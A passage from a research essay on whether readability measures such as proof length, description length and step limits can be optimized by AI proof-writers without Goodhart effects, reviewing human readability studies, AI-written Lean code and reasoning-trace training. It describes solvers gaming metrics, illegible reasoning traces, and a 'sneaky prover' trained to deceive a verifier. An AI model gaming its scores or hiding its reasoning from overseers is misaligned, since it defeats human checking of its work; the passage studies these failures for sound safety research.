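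The narrower range matters for proofs too, because a solver that rewrites a proof chooses among proofs of one theorem, which probably differ less in difficulty than the proofs in a whole library. A strong correlation across many theorems is therefore likely to be weaker among proofs of the same theorem.

The experimental record is also mixed. *Why Readability Formulas Fail* (Bruce, Rubin and Starr, 1981) cites a review in which 39 of 65 studies found that formula scores predicted some measure of reading performance. Only half of the studies that measured comprehension rather than speed found this, and journals are more likely to publish positive results. Mesmer, Hiebert and colleagues (2022) found that the relationship between sentence length and comprehension depended on school grade and subject. The evidence for code is weaker still, as Midolo and colleagues acknowledged.

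Readers' opinions can even contradict readability scores. When 171 naval cadets rated nine sets of instructions for psychological tests, they tended to find instructions harder to understand when the scores rated them easier, with a rank correlation of 0.65 in the wrong direction. The cadets, like LIBRARIAN's judges and Proof-Refactor's human reviewers, gave opinions about clarity, so none of these results shows how well anyone could use what they had read.

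### The Navy's revision experiments

Duffy and U'Ren tested prediction and revision on the same material. They took eight passages from a standard reading test and wrote three new versions of each. In one, they replaced every word that wasn't on a list of common words, which changed 26 percent of the content words. In another, they allowed only simple sentences with at most two phrases, which cut the average sentence from 21.3 words to 9.8. The third combined both changes and lowered the average Flesch–Kincaid grade level from 11.5 to 5.5.

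The rewriters followed ordinary advice on clear writing and didn't try to exploit the formula. The psychologist George Klare, a defender of readability research, had suggested that revision might not help readers who were highly motivated, knew the subject or had plenty of time. Duffy and U'Ren therefore chose conditions in which revision should help. Their readers were 1,169 Navy recruits with a wide range of reading skill, little reason to try hard and no special knowledge of the topics.

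The 230 recruits in the first experiment saw the questions before each passage, read the passage at a leisurely pace and then answered them. Easier words raised the share of correct answers from 60.0 to 63.3 percent, but simpler sentences made no significant difference. The weaker readers did slightly worse on the version with both changes than on the original.

In the second experiment, 571 recruits took the test under heavy time pressure. For the weakest readers, the full revision brought the text from about three grades above their level to about two grades below it. Yet easier words raised their score only from 26.0 to 30.7 percent, and the versions with simpler sentences did no better than the originals. Because people can often answer multiple-choice questions without reading the passage, a third experiment asked 124 recruits to fill in missing words instead. Scores on the full revision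 and the original differed by 1.5 percentage points.

Revision helped noticeably only when recruits had to remember what they read. In the fourth experiment, 244 recruits saw the questions only after the passage was gone, and easier words improved the weaker readers' performance by 13 percent. But this change had improved the formula score the least. Simplifying the sentences as well improved the score much more, but the readers did worse than with easier words alone.

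To check whether the questions were too crude to detect any difference in readability, Duffy and U'Ren calculated separately for each version how well the formula predicted which of the eight passages recruits would find harder. A negative correlation means that recruits answered more questions correctly on passages with easier scores.

| Version | Words per sentence | Grade level | Correlation, questions seen first | Correlation, questions seen after |
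|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.3 | 11.5 | −0.70 | −0.57 |
| Easier words | 22.0 | 10.1 | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| Simpler sentences | 9.8 | 7.3 | −0.65 | −0.68 |
| Both | 10.2 | 5.5 | −0.77 | −0.84 |

The formula predicted fairly well which passages were hard, except in the version with only easier words. But rewriting the passages to improve their formula scores by six grades barely changed how well readers did on the same questions. With only eight passages, the correlations are imprecise. A similar study of university students, using another form of the test, found a correlation of 0.10, or 0.41 after correcting for questions that people could answer without reading. The finding that rewriting barely helped is based on much more data than the finding that the formula predicted difficulty.

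This is causal Goodhart in the sense of Manheim and Garrabrant. Duffy and U'Ren suggest that a conscientious writer uses plain words and short sentences but also organizes the material well and gives examples. The formula measures the first two, which accompany the others in ordinary writing, but a reviser who supplies only those two leaves out much of what helps the reader. Anderson and Davison similarly suggest that a text full of unfamiliar words is usually about an unfamiliar topic, and that the topic is the main cause of difficulty. Anderson and a colleague had tested this in reverse by replacing up to a third of the content words in school texts with harder synonyms, such as "pulverize" for "grind". Across four such studies, vocabulary difficulty explained an average of only 4 percent of the variation in comprehension.

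One of the Navy passages describes Spanish soldiers creeping out of a city at night. The version with easier words replaces the "causeway" they reach with a "highway". The new word is more common, but a causeway crosses water, and without that hint a reader may wonder why the soldiers expect to be safer on "the opposite shore".

### How splitting a sentence removes a reason

Sentence length does the most harm as a target when a long sentence is long because it states a connection. Consider a sentence that Anderson and Davison use:

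*The lights went off because I moved the switch.*

It has nine words and ten syllables, so its Flesch–Kincaid score is 0.39 × 9 + 11.8 × 10/9 − 15.59, or about 1.0. Removing "because" and splitting the sentence gives:

*The lights went off. I moved the switch.*

The two sentences now have eight words and eight syllables in total, so the score is 0.39 × 4 + 11.8 − 15.59, or about −2.2, an improvement of more than three grades. But most readers would now assume that the lights failed first and that the speaker then tried the switch to get them back on, which reverses cause and effect. The word "because" had raised the score both by joining two short sentences into a longer one and by having two syllables.

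Editors have made such changes in real schoolbooks. Bruce and colleagues describe a passage in which a burned tree heals its wounds "by growing new bark". The adapted version splits this into two sentences, one saying that the tree will heal its wounds and the next that it will grow new bark, so the child has to work out that the second explains the first. Davison and Kantor (1982) compared four texts for adults with versions adapted for less skilled readers, and judged that some of the splits and word substitutions made the text harder. The adaptations worked best where the adapter, like a conscientious writer, had considered the order of ideas or what readers already knew. Their evidence is an analysis of the wording, but experiments with readers support their judgment. In studies that Anderson and Davison review, both schoolchildren and college students understood cause and effect better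 when a conjunction such as "because" stated the connection, even though it made the sentences longer.

Other revisions improved comprehension without improving the readability score. Researchers rewrote two stories for third-graders to clarify what pronouns referred to and how events were connected. Both skilled and less skilled readers recalled the central events of the revised stories better, although these versions scored a full grade harder.

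A study of jury instructions compared two ways of revising them. Revisions with shorter sentences and simpler words lowered the readability scores but didn't help adults recall the instructions, and sometimes made recall worse. Revisions based on an analysis of what the instructions meant left the scores about the same but significantly improved recall and paraphrasing. One 17-word sentence explained that contributory negligence must be a "proximate cause" of the injury. The better revision, also 17 words long, said that the plaintiff had helped cause his own injury.

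### Edits that exploit the formula

Tanprasert and Kauchak studied what happens when a program changes text only to improve its readability score. They made trivial edits to the output of five systems that simplify news articles, such as inserting a full stop at a random point in a sentence or replacing its longest word with "the".

Adding a random full stop to every sentence lowered one system's Flesch–Kincaid score from 5.0 to 1.4. Also replacing the longest word lowered it to 0.2, and the same two edits took another system's score just below zero. Adding a full stop to only one sentence in ten moved the first system ahead of all the others on this measure.

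Two other automatic metrics, SARI and BLEU, compare the output with simplifications written by people. Both barely changed after that smaller edit. Even with the most destructive edits to every sentence, SARI never changed by more than 0.004, while BLEU fell from 0.237 to 0.171. Adding more automatic metrics therefore gave only partial protection. Tanprasert and Kauchak did not test these edits on readers, though most people would reject a sentence with a full stop inserted at random.

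Lean rejects code with broken syntax, so a proof checker would block the crudest of these edits. But it would accept a proof whose comments no longer give the reason for a step, just as a grammar checker accepts the two sentences about the lights. The edits that are hardest to detect automatically are therefore the most relevant to proofs.

The inventors of readability formulas foresaw some of this. Klare warned writers not to "write to the formula", and Bruce and colleagues say a formula should be used only on text that is "honestly written", with some purpose other than satisfying the formula. Training a solver on the score breaks this condition by design. These studies show that a proxy can predict comprehension but fail as a target, and that crude edits can exploit it. The rewriters were people following guidelines or programs making random edits, so the studies did not test how far a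 strong solver would alter its output to satisfy a formula, or how much comprehension would suffer. In the Navy experiments, comprehension mostly stayed the same.

### Length and new concepts in sets of rules

Some studies of machine-learning models come closer to testing description length, because they vary the number of definitions a reader has to use. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked people to work with short sets of if-then rules that supposedly explained a computer's recommendations. The computer recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants predicted the recommendation, checked a given one, or decided whether it would change if one fact changed.

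The researchers varied the number and length of the rules, how often conditions recurred, and the number of new concepts. They also varied whether a recurring combination of conditions had a name, defined at the top, or was written out in full each time. They expected names to make people faster because, as in a two-part code, a name shortens every rule that uses it.

In an earlier report with nearly the same title, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), named concepts made people slower. The three outcomes also came apart:

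- **Speed.** More lines slowed people most. The regression coefficient for length was 3.8 for meals and 3.3 for medicines, against 2.4 and 2.1 for repeated conditions.
- **Accuracy.** None of the changes had much effect. Accuracy tended to fall slightly with length and repetition, and may have risen slightly with more new concepts.
- **Stated preference.** People gave longer and more repetitive rules worse ratings. They gave somewhat better ratings when a recurring combination had no name of its own.

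People got through shorter explanations faster and liked them better. But they mostly coped with harder explanations by taking more time. Measuring only accuracy would have missed that extra time, and a designer who relied only on ratings might have removed named concepts that, if anything, made people slightly more accurate.

The later report by Lage and colleagues concludes that new concepts affect performance more than repetition does, across all three tasks and both subject areas. A two-part code, however, favours a new definition whenever it saves enough repetition. The experiment doesn't show that definitions are bad for readers in general, because each question concerned a different alien and participants had little chance to get used to a name, unlike mathematicians who use a definition for years.

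Whether the reader recognizes the concept probably also matters. Lage and colleagues point out that the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. This grouping helps people who already know the three agencies. Splitting the letters into CIAF, BIN and SA also makes three groups, but would help much less. They also cite experiments in which people sometimes worked out a program's output faster when they recognized the intermediate concepts. That fits the effect of readable function names in *LILO*, though the reader there was a language model.

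Shorter isn't always better, even for simple models. Lage and colleagues cite two studies in which larger models were sometimes more interpretable, and another in which people needed a complete explanation to form an accurate picture of how a recommendation system worked. In a study of medical decision software, however, very detailed explanations increased trust but also led people to rely on the software too much.

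### Following a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested several kinds of understanding in four experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple formula, which used two features of each apartment for some participants and eight for others. Within each group, some could see how much each feature added to the price, while the rest saw only the result. The two versions gave identical predictions for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

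In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the two-feature formula were much better at guessing its predictions. The result was the same in the second experiment, which had 750 people and used prices closer to the US average. By this test, the small, visible model was clearly the most readable.

The small formula did no better on the other tests. On typical apartments, people would have done best to accept the prediction, but those who saw the small formula followed it no more closely than those who saw only the results of the large one. In the first experiment, they rated their confidence in it 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale, but their own estimates didn't reflect this. The difference disappeared in the second experiment.

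The researchers also included apartments for which the formula was badly wrong. It added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In both experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. Those who could see it also made larger errors in estimating the sale price of a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

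Of the groups shown the model in four different ways, the one shown the whole eight-feature formula was the least accurate at predicting the formula's output and, on typical apartments, at estimating prices. This comparison wasn't planned in advance, but the pattern appeared in both experiments.

Too much information seems to be part of the reason. When a note pointed out the unusual apartments, people who could see the formula corrected its mistakes about as well as everyone else. People also did better when they made their own estimates before seeing the model, perhaps because this made them more likely to notice that an apartment was odd.

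The participants were laypeople using a formula with at most eight terms, so the size of these effects may not carry over to specialists reading proofs. But following an argument and finding a mistake in it are different abilities for specialists too, and a presentation that makes an argument easier to follow could make its mistakes harder to find. If an experiment on shortened proofs tested only whether readers could follow the steps, the version that scored best could be one in which they would overlook a planted error.

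## Observations of AI-written mathematics and reasoning traces

Formal mathematics is a good place to see what AI systems write when nobody rewards them for readability. Developers can automatically reward any proof that Lean accepts, and many seem to have rewarded little else, though few publish the details. Complaints about these proofs therefore provide a baseline for how AI systems write before anyone adds a score for brevity or modularity. They aren't examples of Goodhart's law acting on a readability measure, because no such measure was the target.

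### The sphere-packing formalization

In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that the E8 lattice gives the densest packing of equal spheres in eight dimensions. In March 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan began formalizing the proof in Lean. As Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues explain in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (2026), they wanted a proof that people could read, maintain and reuse. By February 2026 the team had written about 20,000 lines of code and a blueprint, a detailed plan in ordinary mathematical language. That month Gauss, an AI model from Math, Inc., finished the formal proof in five days, and the code grew to 80,000 lines. Compressing and refactoring it later cut it to 60,000 lines, which was harder than generating the proof.

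Hariharan and colleagues, one of whom works at Math, Inc., list specific faults in what Gauss wrote:

- It introduced many small definitions with little or no API, the supporting lemmas that let other proofs use a definition without unpacking it. A human would have written many of these definitions out inside the proofs.
- It repeated local patterns instead of turning them into shared lemmas.
- Some of its proofs ran to hundreds of lines, while others established trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2.
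- It proved special cases of results that Mathlib already contains, such as the Fourier transform of a Gaussian with one particular variance.

However, Gauss also proved a general result about modular forms that the blueprint had envisaged but the main theorem didn't strictly need. Hariharan and colleagues don't describe how Math, Inc. trained Gauss, so it is unknown whether or how the training rewarded readability.

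Gauss then formalized Viazovska's companion result in 24 dimensions. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American that this time the model had only the published paper to work from and turned it into about 120,000 lines of Lean. In *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026), Math, Inc. called this the only formalization of Fields Medal-winning work from this century.

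The dispute that followed was about the value of the proofs, not their correctness. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the age of AI*, calls the formalization on its own "close to worthless", because nobody had doubted Viazovska's result. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes the code for both dimensions as a 200,000-line "blob" with no intelligible interface. He says it lacks what Alex Kontorovich calls "canonization", which means making a formalization general, reusable and compatible with the rest of the library. This often requires changing the definitions and sometimes the theorem's statement.

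Some of the critics had a stake in the outcome. Hariharan told Scientific American that his team had spent two years on the project and had planned to base part of a student's thesis on it. Bessis adds that once Math, Inc. had claimed the first formalization, nobody could earn much credit by cleaning it up. He quotes the Lean expert Patrick Massot's prediction that AI companies would turn the field into a "giant radioactive wasteland". This anger is poor evidence about readability, but the list of faults is better evidence because an employee of Math, Inc. co-wrote the paper containing it.

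Bessis also explains why correct human proofs are usually more intelligible. People generally have to develop new concepts to find a hard proof, so the proof has to make sense at least to its author. Rewarding mathematicians for theorems therefore also produced understanding, as long as people wrote the proofs. If he is right, AI has made correctness an unreliable proxy for understanding, a role it served long before any structural measure existed.

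First Proof is a set of ten research-level questions that mathematicians released in February 2026 to test AI systems. The mathematician Daniel Litt judged that the systems had together solved between six and eight of them. He could usually identify the main ideas in the human solutions, but in the AI solutions they were "often completely unclear". The human authors also often invented terms for what they were doing, whereas the models seldom did. Only one of the AI solutions had a credible formalization, so the problem also occurs outside Lean code.

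Bessis imagined that an AI company might produce an unintelligible proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in two million lines of Lean, though he didn't expect exactly that to happen. Alpöge's proof was more than eight times as long.

### Complaints from the Lean community

Several of the same faults came up in a discussion that began before Math, Inc.'s announcement. In *sloplib* (4 February 2026), Buzzard asked other Lean users what would go wrong with a separate library that AI systems wrote and maintained. He imagined proofs ten times longer than an expert's, unnecessary definitions with no API, and lemmas that belonged inside other proofs. This was a thought experiment based on his impressions of AI-written code, but Markus de Medeiros described a real case in which someone had used AI to translate a library from a similar proof assistant, and the code came out about ten times as long. The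 early stages looked reasonable, but the later ones, which depended on them, were full of huge proof terms.

Joseph Myers suspected that such excess multiplies, though nobody in the discussion measured this. If each level of a development is ten times too long, a result that rests on three levels would be a thousand times too long.

Others defended unreadable proofs for some purposes. Buzzard suggested that they might be enough for a tool that only checks whether published theorems are true. Terence Tao pointed to the Equational Theories Project, which settled 22 million questions about whether one algebraic law implies another. Almost all the proofs came from automated tools and offer no insight. Tao still considers such work useful for exploring mathematics, but not a substitute for traditional research.

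*Proofs and the tools they use* (Macbeth, 2025) is clearer about the rewards. Macbeth collected Lean proofs from papers on AI systems and set her own versions beside them. She says the developers trained these systems only to produce proofs and didn't reward short or "good" ones. One AI-written solution consisted largely of irrelevant steps, and the models generally didn't use the full strength of Lean's automation. Macbeth says she chose most of the examples to criticize them, and her talk dates from April 2025, so the examples can't show how often current systems write this way.

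Her rewrites complicate the earlier worry about hidden computation. She favours proofs with a few steps, each of which calls a standard algorithm for a precisely defined task. In one competition problem, she first shows that *y*² is at most 517, so the whole number *y* lies between −22 and 22, and then has Lean try every case. Most of the proof is computation, but the reader knows why there are only 45 cases to try. In another, she writes down an expression that is clearly never negative and has Lean check that it equals twice the quantity in question. Such proofs are short and still contain the idea. They would score better than the rambling originals on a token count, but a bare command that did the same job would score better still.

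### Measuring a whole library

In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) randomly sampled 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's library of AI-written Lean mathematics and compared their proof terms, the full derivations that Lean's kernel checks, with those in Mathlib. The table also includes two human research projects, and its figures are medians over the projects in each group.

| | Mathlib | OpenAI's library | Human research projects |
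|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per theorem | 18.5 | 27.0 | 29.0 |
| Intermediate claims per 100 steps | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.64 |
| Intermediate claims never used | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Assumptions never used | 8% | 12% | 14% |

An intermediate claim can shorten a proof if the proof uses it several times. Aryal compared each proof with a version that replaces each use of an intermediate claim with the claim's proof. In OpenAI's library, 40 percent of the proofs were longer with their claims than without them, compared with 13 percent in Mathlib. Aryal also estimated how much each proof could be shortened by proving every repeated piece once and reusing it. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31 percent of the possible reduction and Mathlib's achieved 73 percent. Among proofs that used no automation, the figures were 55 and 86 percent.

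These differences support the complaints about repetition and pointless claims, but the human research projects weaken the case that AI causes all the clutter. Their proofs were about as long as OpenAI's and left as many claims and assumptions unused. Reviewers polish contributions to Mathlib before accepting them, so unfinished human work also looks untidy by comparison. OpenAI's library clearly differed from the human projects only in its number of intermediate claims, and that comparison rests on just 11 compiled subprojects. OpenAI's proofs were longer than Mathlib's mostly because automation writes long derivations into the proof term, which readers of the source text don't see.

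Aryal's study of the text itself is relevant to description length. A simple language model trained on Mathlib needed 5.15 bits per token for unseen Mathlib text, 6.67 for human research code and 7.00 for OpenAI's code. Names accounted for about three quarters of the gap between Mathlib and OpenAI's code. The parts of the human projects intended for Mathlib also needed 5.15 bits per token. The score therefore measured mainly how closely an author followed Mathlib's conventions. Kovačič and colleagues used a far more capable language model for their description-length score, but a low score could still partly reflect familiar style.

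### Would penalizing length fix these faults?

In the discussion that Buzzard started, Bolton Bailey blamed the length of AI-written proofs on training that doesn't aim for short ones, and suggested that length causes many of their other problems. PreCFSG's *Guidelines for AI‑Generated Formal Proofs* accordingly proposes a penalty proportional to the length of each proof, to encourage systems to split long proofs into lemmas.

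A penalty proportional to proof length gives no reason to split a proof. Suppose a system divides a 1,000-line proof into ten lemmas with 100-line proofs and five-line statements. The proofs still total 1,000 lines, or 1,050 with the statements, before counting the text that joins the lemmas. A penalty on the square of each proof's length would favour the split, because ten times 100² is a tenth of 1,000². But it would also favour any other division into ten equal parts, including one that separates a step from its reason and produces lemmas nobody can reuse.

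The table compares the main complaints with the incentives from a penalty on the total number of tokens, including definitions and lemmas.

| Complaint | Incentive from the penalty |
|---|---|
| Repeated patterns | Share them |
| Proving what Mathlib already contains | Cite Mathlib |
| Claims that nothing uses | Delete them |
| Trivial definitions used once | Write them out in the proof |
| Useful definitions without an API | Leave the API out |
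| Arguments that are too specific | Generalize only if it saves text |

Such a penalty would address much of the trouble Hariharan and colleagues found in Gauss's code. But it would leave useful definitions without their supporting lemmas, because a lemma that no proof uses yet adds length without shortening anything else. If the penalty covered only proofs, as proposed in PreCFSG, a system could also avoid it by moving material into definitions, and AI-written code already has too many of those according to the same guidelines.

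Shortening a proof can also preserve the wrong argument. Buzzard criticized a contributor who had tried to shorten a 30-line special-case calculation for an AI-written lemma about polynomials of different degrees. The lemma should have followed from the general fact that a function which grows more slowly than another can exceed it only on a bounded set.

A length penalty also can't distinguish useful intermediate claims from the pointless ones in OpenAI's library. An intermediate claim, like a name, saves no space if the proof uses it only once. By Aryal's figures, Mathlib's proofs use 74 percent of their intermediate claims exactly once, and these claims organize the proofs without shortening them.

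Current AI-written proofs contain a lot that readers don't need, so a mild length penalty would probably improve many of them. A strong one could also remove explanations, as in one of the shortened proofs that Gu and colleagues printed.

### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes while it works toward an answer. Traces are closer than Lean code to a real test of structural measures, because some developers explicitly penalize length when training models.

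*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model rewarded for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. Its traces grew longer during training, but they were hard to read and mixed languages. To make R1's traces more readable, DeepSeek-AI added a language-consistency reward, the proportion of words in the trace that belong to the target language, even though it slightly reduced the model's performance. If the target were English, a 200-word trace with 150 English words would score 0.75. This structural measure addresses only language mixing, so an argument that nobody can follow would still score 1 if every word were English.

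The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, rewarded brevity directly. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the reward depends on how the length ℓ of each compares with the shortest and longest. A correct answer earns an additional

0.5 − (ℓ − ℓ_min) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min),

which is 0.5 for the shortest answer and −0.5 for the longest. An incorrect answer can lose points for length but can't gain any for brevity. The Kimi Team judged the results by accuracy and the number of tokens, and neither shows whether people can still follow the shorter traces.

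*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined the legibility of traces from 14 reasoning models. Many of the models wrote illegible traces but gave readable final answers, and the traces were less legible on harder questions. These results don't show that a length penalty was responsible, because developers seldom publish their full training rewards. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read even as they grew longer, so training for correct answers may be enough to cause this.

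The evidence that length penalties make traces illegible is thin. A terse trace from a model with an undisclosed reward could reflect a length penalty, the pursuit of correct answers or habits from earlier training. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train copies of the same model with and without the penalty and test whether people can follow each copy's reasoning.

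## Which measures would resist a strong optimizer

Some alternatives to plain length, branch counts and reuse counts restrict what the solver may write, and others test whether a weaker AI system can use the result. The important questions about each are how it works, which of the earlier constructions it blocks, what unreadable output would still score well, and whether it relies on a model of the human reader. The last question matters because designers of restricted AI chose structural measures to avoid such a model.

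### A fixed vocabulary

The designer can allow only the definitions in an existing human library, such as Mathlib. This blocks opaque definitions and most dense notation, because the optimizer can't make one symbol stand for 40 tokens without adding a definition. The rule needs no data about readers except the library, which contains concepts that people found useful.

A solver can get around the ban. Lean lets an author prove that an object with certain properties exists and then name that object. The solver could prove that "there is a function *f* such that…" by supplying its private concept, then use *f* for the rest of the proof. Banning such statements would also ban ordinary ones, such as "there is a number δ such that…", which mathematicians write all the time. The ban also allows overloaded lemmas, since joining five known facts with "and" takes no new definition. Wolfram's proof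 obeys the rule too, because its lemmas all use the single operation in his axiom.

The rule would also make some proofs much longer. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needed over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, and a solver who couldn't add definitions would have to write out each missing concept every time it was used. If Bessis is right that people find hard proofs by developing new concepts, the rule also forbids much of what makes those proofs intelligible. People could approve new definitions one at a time, but the designer would then be relying on human judgement again.

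### Description length under a model trained on human text

LIBRARIAN's score relies on a language model trained on human code, so strange notation is allowed but takes more bits to encode than familiar constructions, which discourages labels such as "fn_42".

But familiar text can still be uninformative. A solver could name an opaque definition "convexity_bound", and the language model may assign that name as much probability as an accurate one. One-word commands such as "omega" hide computation but add few bits, because they are common in human proofs. Strange notation also adds fewer bits with repeated use, because language models predict partly from earlier text. If the model gives a new symbol a probability of 1/1,024 at first and 1/4 after many appearances, the symbol adds 10 bits at first and 2 bits later. In a long proof, the first uses hardly affect the total.

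Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, came close to testing such a charge, though that wasn't their aim. They trained a language model at OpenAI on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. A small penalty discouraged it from moving away from its starting point, a model tuned on mathematics that included human-written proofs. The penalty is the average of

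log π(*y*) − log π₀(*y*),

where π(*y*) and π₀(*y*) are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to a solution *y*. Since −log π₀(*y*) is the description length of *y* under the starting model, the solver paid for text that this model found unlikely. Its solutions still grew longer, because it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible. The penalty was small, so the result shows only that a light charge isn't enough.

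This measure contains a model of people, but it models what they write rather than what they understand. Aryal's bits-per-token results mainly reflected how closely authors followed Mathlib's conventions, and a solver could learn those conventions without learning to explain anything.

### Steps that a person would find obvious

A designer can also limit how much each step of a proof may do, as the proof assistant Mizar does. According to TPTP's *Mizar Proof Structure*, its checker is deliberately limited and is meant to accept only steps that are neither too strong nor too simple for people. Authors have to break harder steps into smaller ones.

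The logician Martin Davis gave an exact criterion for obviousness, and *Computer aided reasoning* describes a Mizar checker that uses it. Roughly, a step is obvious if it uses each general premise at most once. Suppose the premise is that every number in a sequence is smaller than the next. Showing that the first number is smaller than the second uses this premise once, so the step is obvious. Showing that the first is smaller than the third uses it twice, so the author has to write an intermediate comparison. Piotr Rudnicki addressed the same problem in *Obvious inferences* (1987).

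This limit prevents long computations from being hidden inside a single step. The command that tries just over a million true-or-false assignments would become more than a million written steps, so a proof that shows which requirements conflict would score better on length. For the theorem about remainders modulo 1,199, the explanation would also score better than the original proof, because multiplying by 50 takes a handful of small steps, while testing every value from −448 to −1 takes hundreds. The two measures work well together here, because a limit on the size of each step would, on its own, accept a proof with a million small steps.

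However, what counts as obvious depends on the checker. Naumowicz connected Mizar to a SAT solver, a program that searches for assignments satisfying a logical formula, so that the checker would accept a theorem about unions and intersections as obvious and authors could delete its proof. The theorem is no more obvious to a person than before. *A Mizar Mode for HOL* notes that many proof styles spell out steps that people would skip, while decision procedures compress a lot of mathematics into one line. A designer must therefore fix the limit before training and keep the solver from changing the checker.

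Dense notation also passes the limit if the checker unfolds definitions automatically. More seriously, the limit applies to each step but not to the order of the proof's ideas or the reason for each. The pattern-matching steps in Wolfram's proof are about as small as steps can be, yet a reader could confirm every one and still have no idea why the proof works. The measure does have the advantage of needing hardly any model of the reader, because people choose the limit once and the solver learns nothing else about them.

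### Reuse on problems the solver has not seen

Definitions that come from accidental repetition should be useless elsewhere, so a designer can test for them by scoring every definition on problems withheld until the definitions are final. In the earlier example of a two-part code, defining a six-token fragment adds eight tokens, and each use saves five. If the fragment appears in only one in 1,000 other proofs, it will save an average of half a token across 100 new proofs, far less than the eight it adds. A concept used in one in ten new proofs would save 50 tokens.

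Overloaded lemmas pass this test, because new proofs can cite a bundle of five useful facts as easily as old proofs can. The result also depends on which problems the designer withholds. Wolfram's 49 lemmas would do well on any number of new theorems, as long as the proofs all started from his axiom. If the solver writes the new proofs itself, its roundabout constructions will recur in them, so names for those constructions will look useful.

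The problems also stop being unseen once the designer trains on the scores. Over many rounds the solver would fit its definitions to the problems, so people have to supply new ones each round, but the measure doesn't need a model of a reader.

### Libraries that weaker agents have to use

The solver's private habits matter less if somebody else has to use its definitions. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with software. In its benchmark, LibraryDesignBench, an AI agent receives a list of things a library must do and two or three example problems, but decides how to organize the library. Three less capable agents then write programs with it. The benchmark has 15 such tasks in four programming languages, with 242 problems in total.

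A program that passes a share *q* of its tests earns *q*² × ρ, where ρ measures simplicity. ρ is the average of four ratios, one each for lines of code, branches and two other counts of size or complexity. Each ratio is the count for an expert's reference program divided by the count for the agent's program, capped at 1. A program that passes every test but is one and a half times the reference's size earns 0.67. One that matches the reference's size but fails a fifth of the tests earns 0.64.

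The best libraries, written by Claude Opus 5.5, scored 48.9 out of 100, compared with 46.6 for established human libraries and 34.4 for no library. The programs passed about 85 percent of their tests in every condition, so the difference came almost entirely from simplicity.

Orlanski and colleagues then examined 810 programs that failed some tests and were longer than their references. They traced 64 percent of the cases of excess code to rigid or hard-to-use interfaces and only 14 percent to missing features. In a separate analysis of 180 programs, 41 percent of the lines that agents had rebuilt duplicated features that were in the library but hidden or broken. Counting the parts of a library wouldn't reveal such faults. A test of this kind should therefore catch many opaque definitions, as well as lemmas like the compactness lemma that applied only to a single sequence of rationals.

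But the benchmark scores the users' programs, not the library's internal code. A solver could provide one function for each expected task and fill it with code nobody can follow, much as it could move a whole proof into a helper lemma. Static measures of the users' code still determine the simplicity score, although the cap removes any reward for golfing below the reference. The benchmark also tests reuse only partly on unseen problems, because the two or three examples remain among the roughly 16 scored problems per task.

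Designing for machine users can also produce libraries that differ more from human ones. By default, the agents reproduced the abstractions of the human library in 11 of the 15 tasks. The researchers then told GPT-6 Astra that only coding agents would use its libraries and that the score depended on how little code those agents wrote. They also had it write usage examples and test its designs on other agents. Its score rose from 44.1 to 46.4, while the share of names in common with the human libraries fell from 19.4 to 13.4 percent. In one task, GPT-6 Astra replaced chains of general commands with single calls, each made for a particular job. People might find those libraries easier too, but the study didn't test this.

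This measure does include a model of humans, because the user agents learned from human code. One agent searched libraries for the names it expected and overlooked features it didn't recall. Familiar names therefore improve the score, and probably help people too.

### Prover–verifier games

In their main experiment, Kirchner and colleagues used a weaker system to check the output instead of building on it. They trained a small verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and a larger prover to play two roles. The helpful prover earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and the sneaky prover earned one for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly. The verifier then trained on solutions from both, and the cycle repeated. Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting every correct solution from the helpful prover and no incorrect solution from any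 sneaky prover.

People then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Over the rounds, they became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they did about as well as on solutions from the starting model, although the prover now solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than a model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the figures at about 60 percent for the prover and 80 percent for the model trained only for correctness.

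The verifier's size mattered. Verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power worked. One with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one as large as the prover left the solutions hard to read. Poorly chosen settings may explain both failures, but a designer can't assume any weak model will work, and the right size may change as solvers improve. The opposing roles may matter too. When the only reward was for convincing the verifier, human accuracy didn't change significantly over the rounds, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

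The game penalizes anything that makes mistakes hard to spot, such as dense notation or scattered logic. It fits Lean proofs less well, because Lean's kernel rejects every incorrect proof, so the sneaky prover can't get one accepted. A designer would have to use prose explanations, or proofs with a broken step that the verifier must judge without running Lean. Even then, a solution could be easy to check line by line but contain no idea that a reader could take away.

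The game also awkwardly reintroduces a model of the reader. The verifier was trained on human text, the helpful prover learns what convinces it, and the sneaky prover learns to deceive it. Pilot data with similar flaws suggest that people also became worse at catching the sneaky prover's mistakes as training went on.

### From weak machines to people

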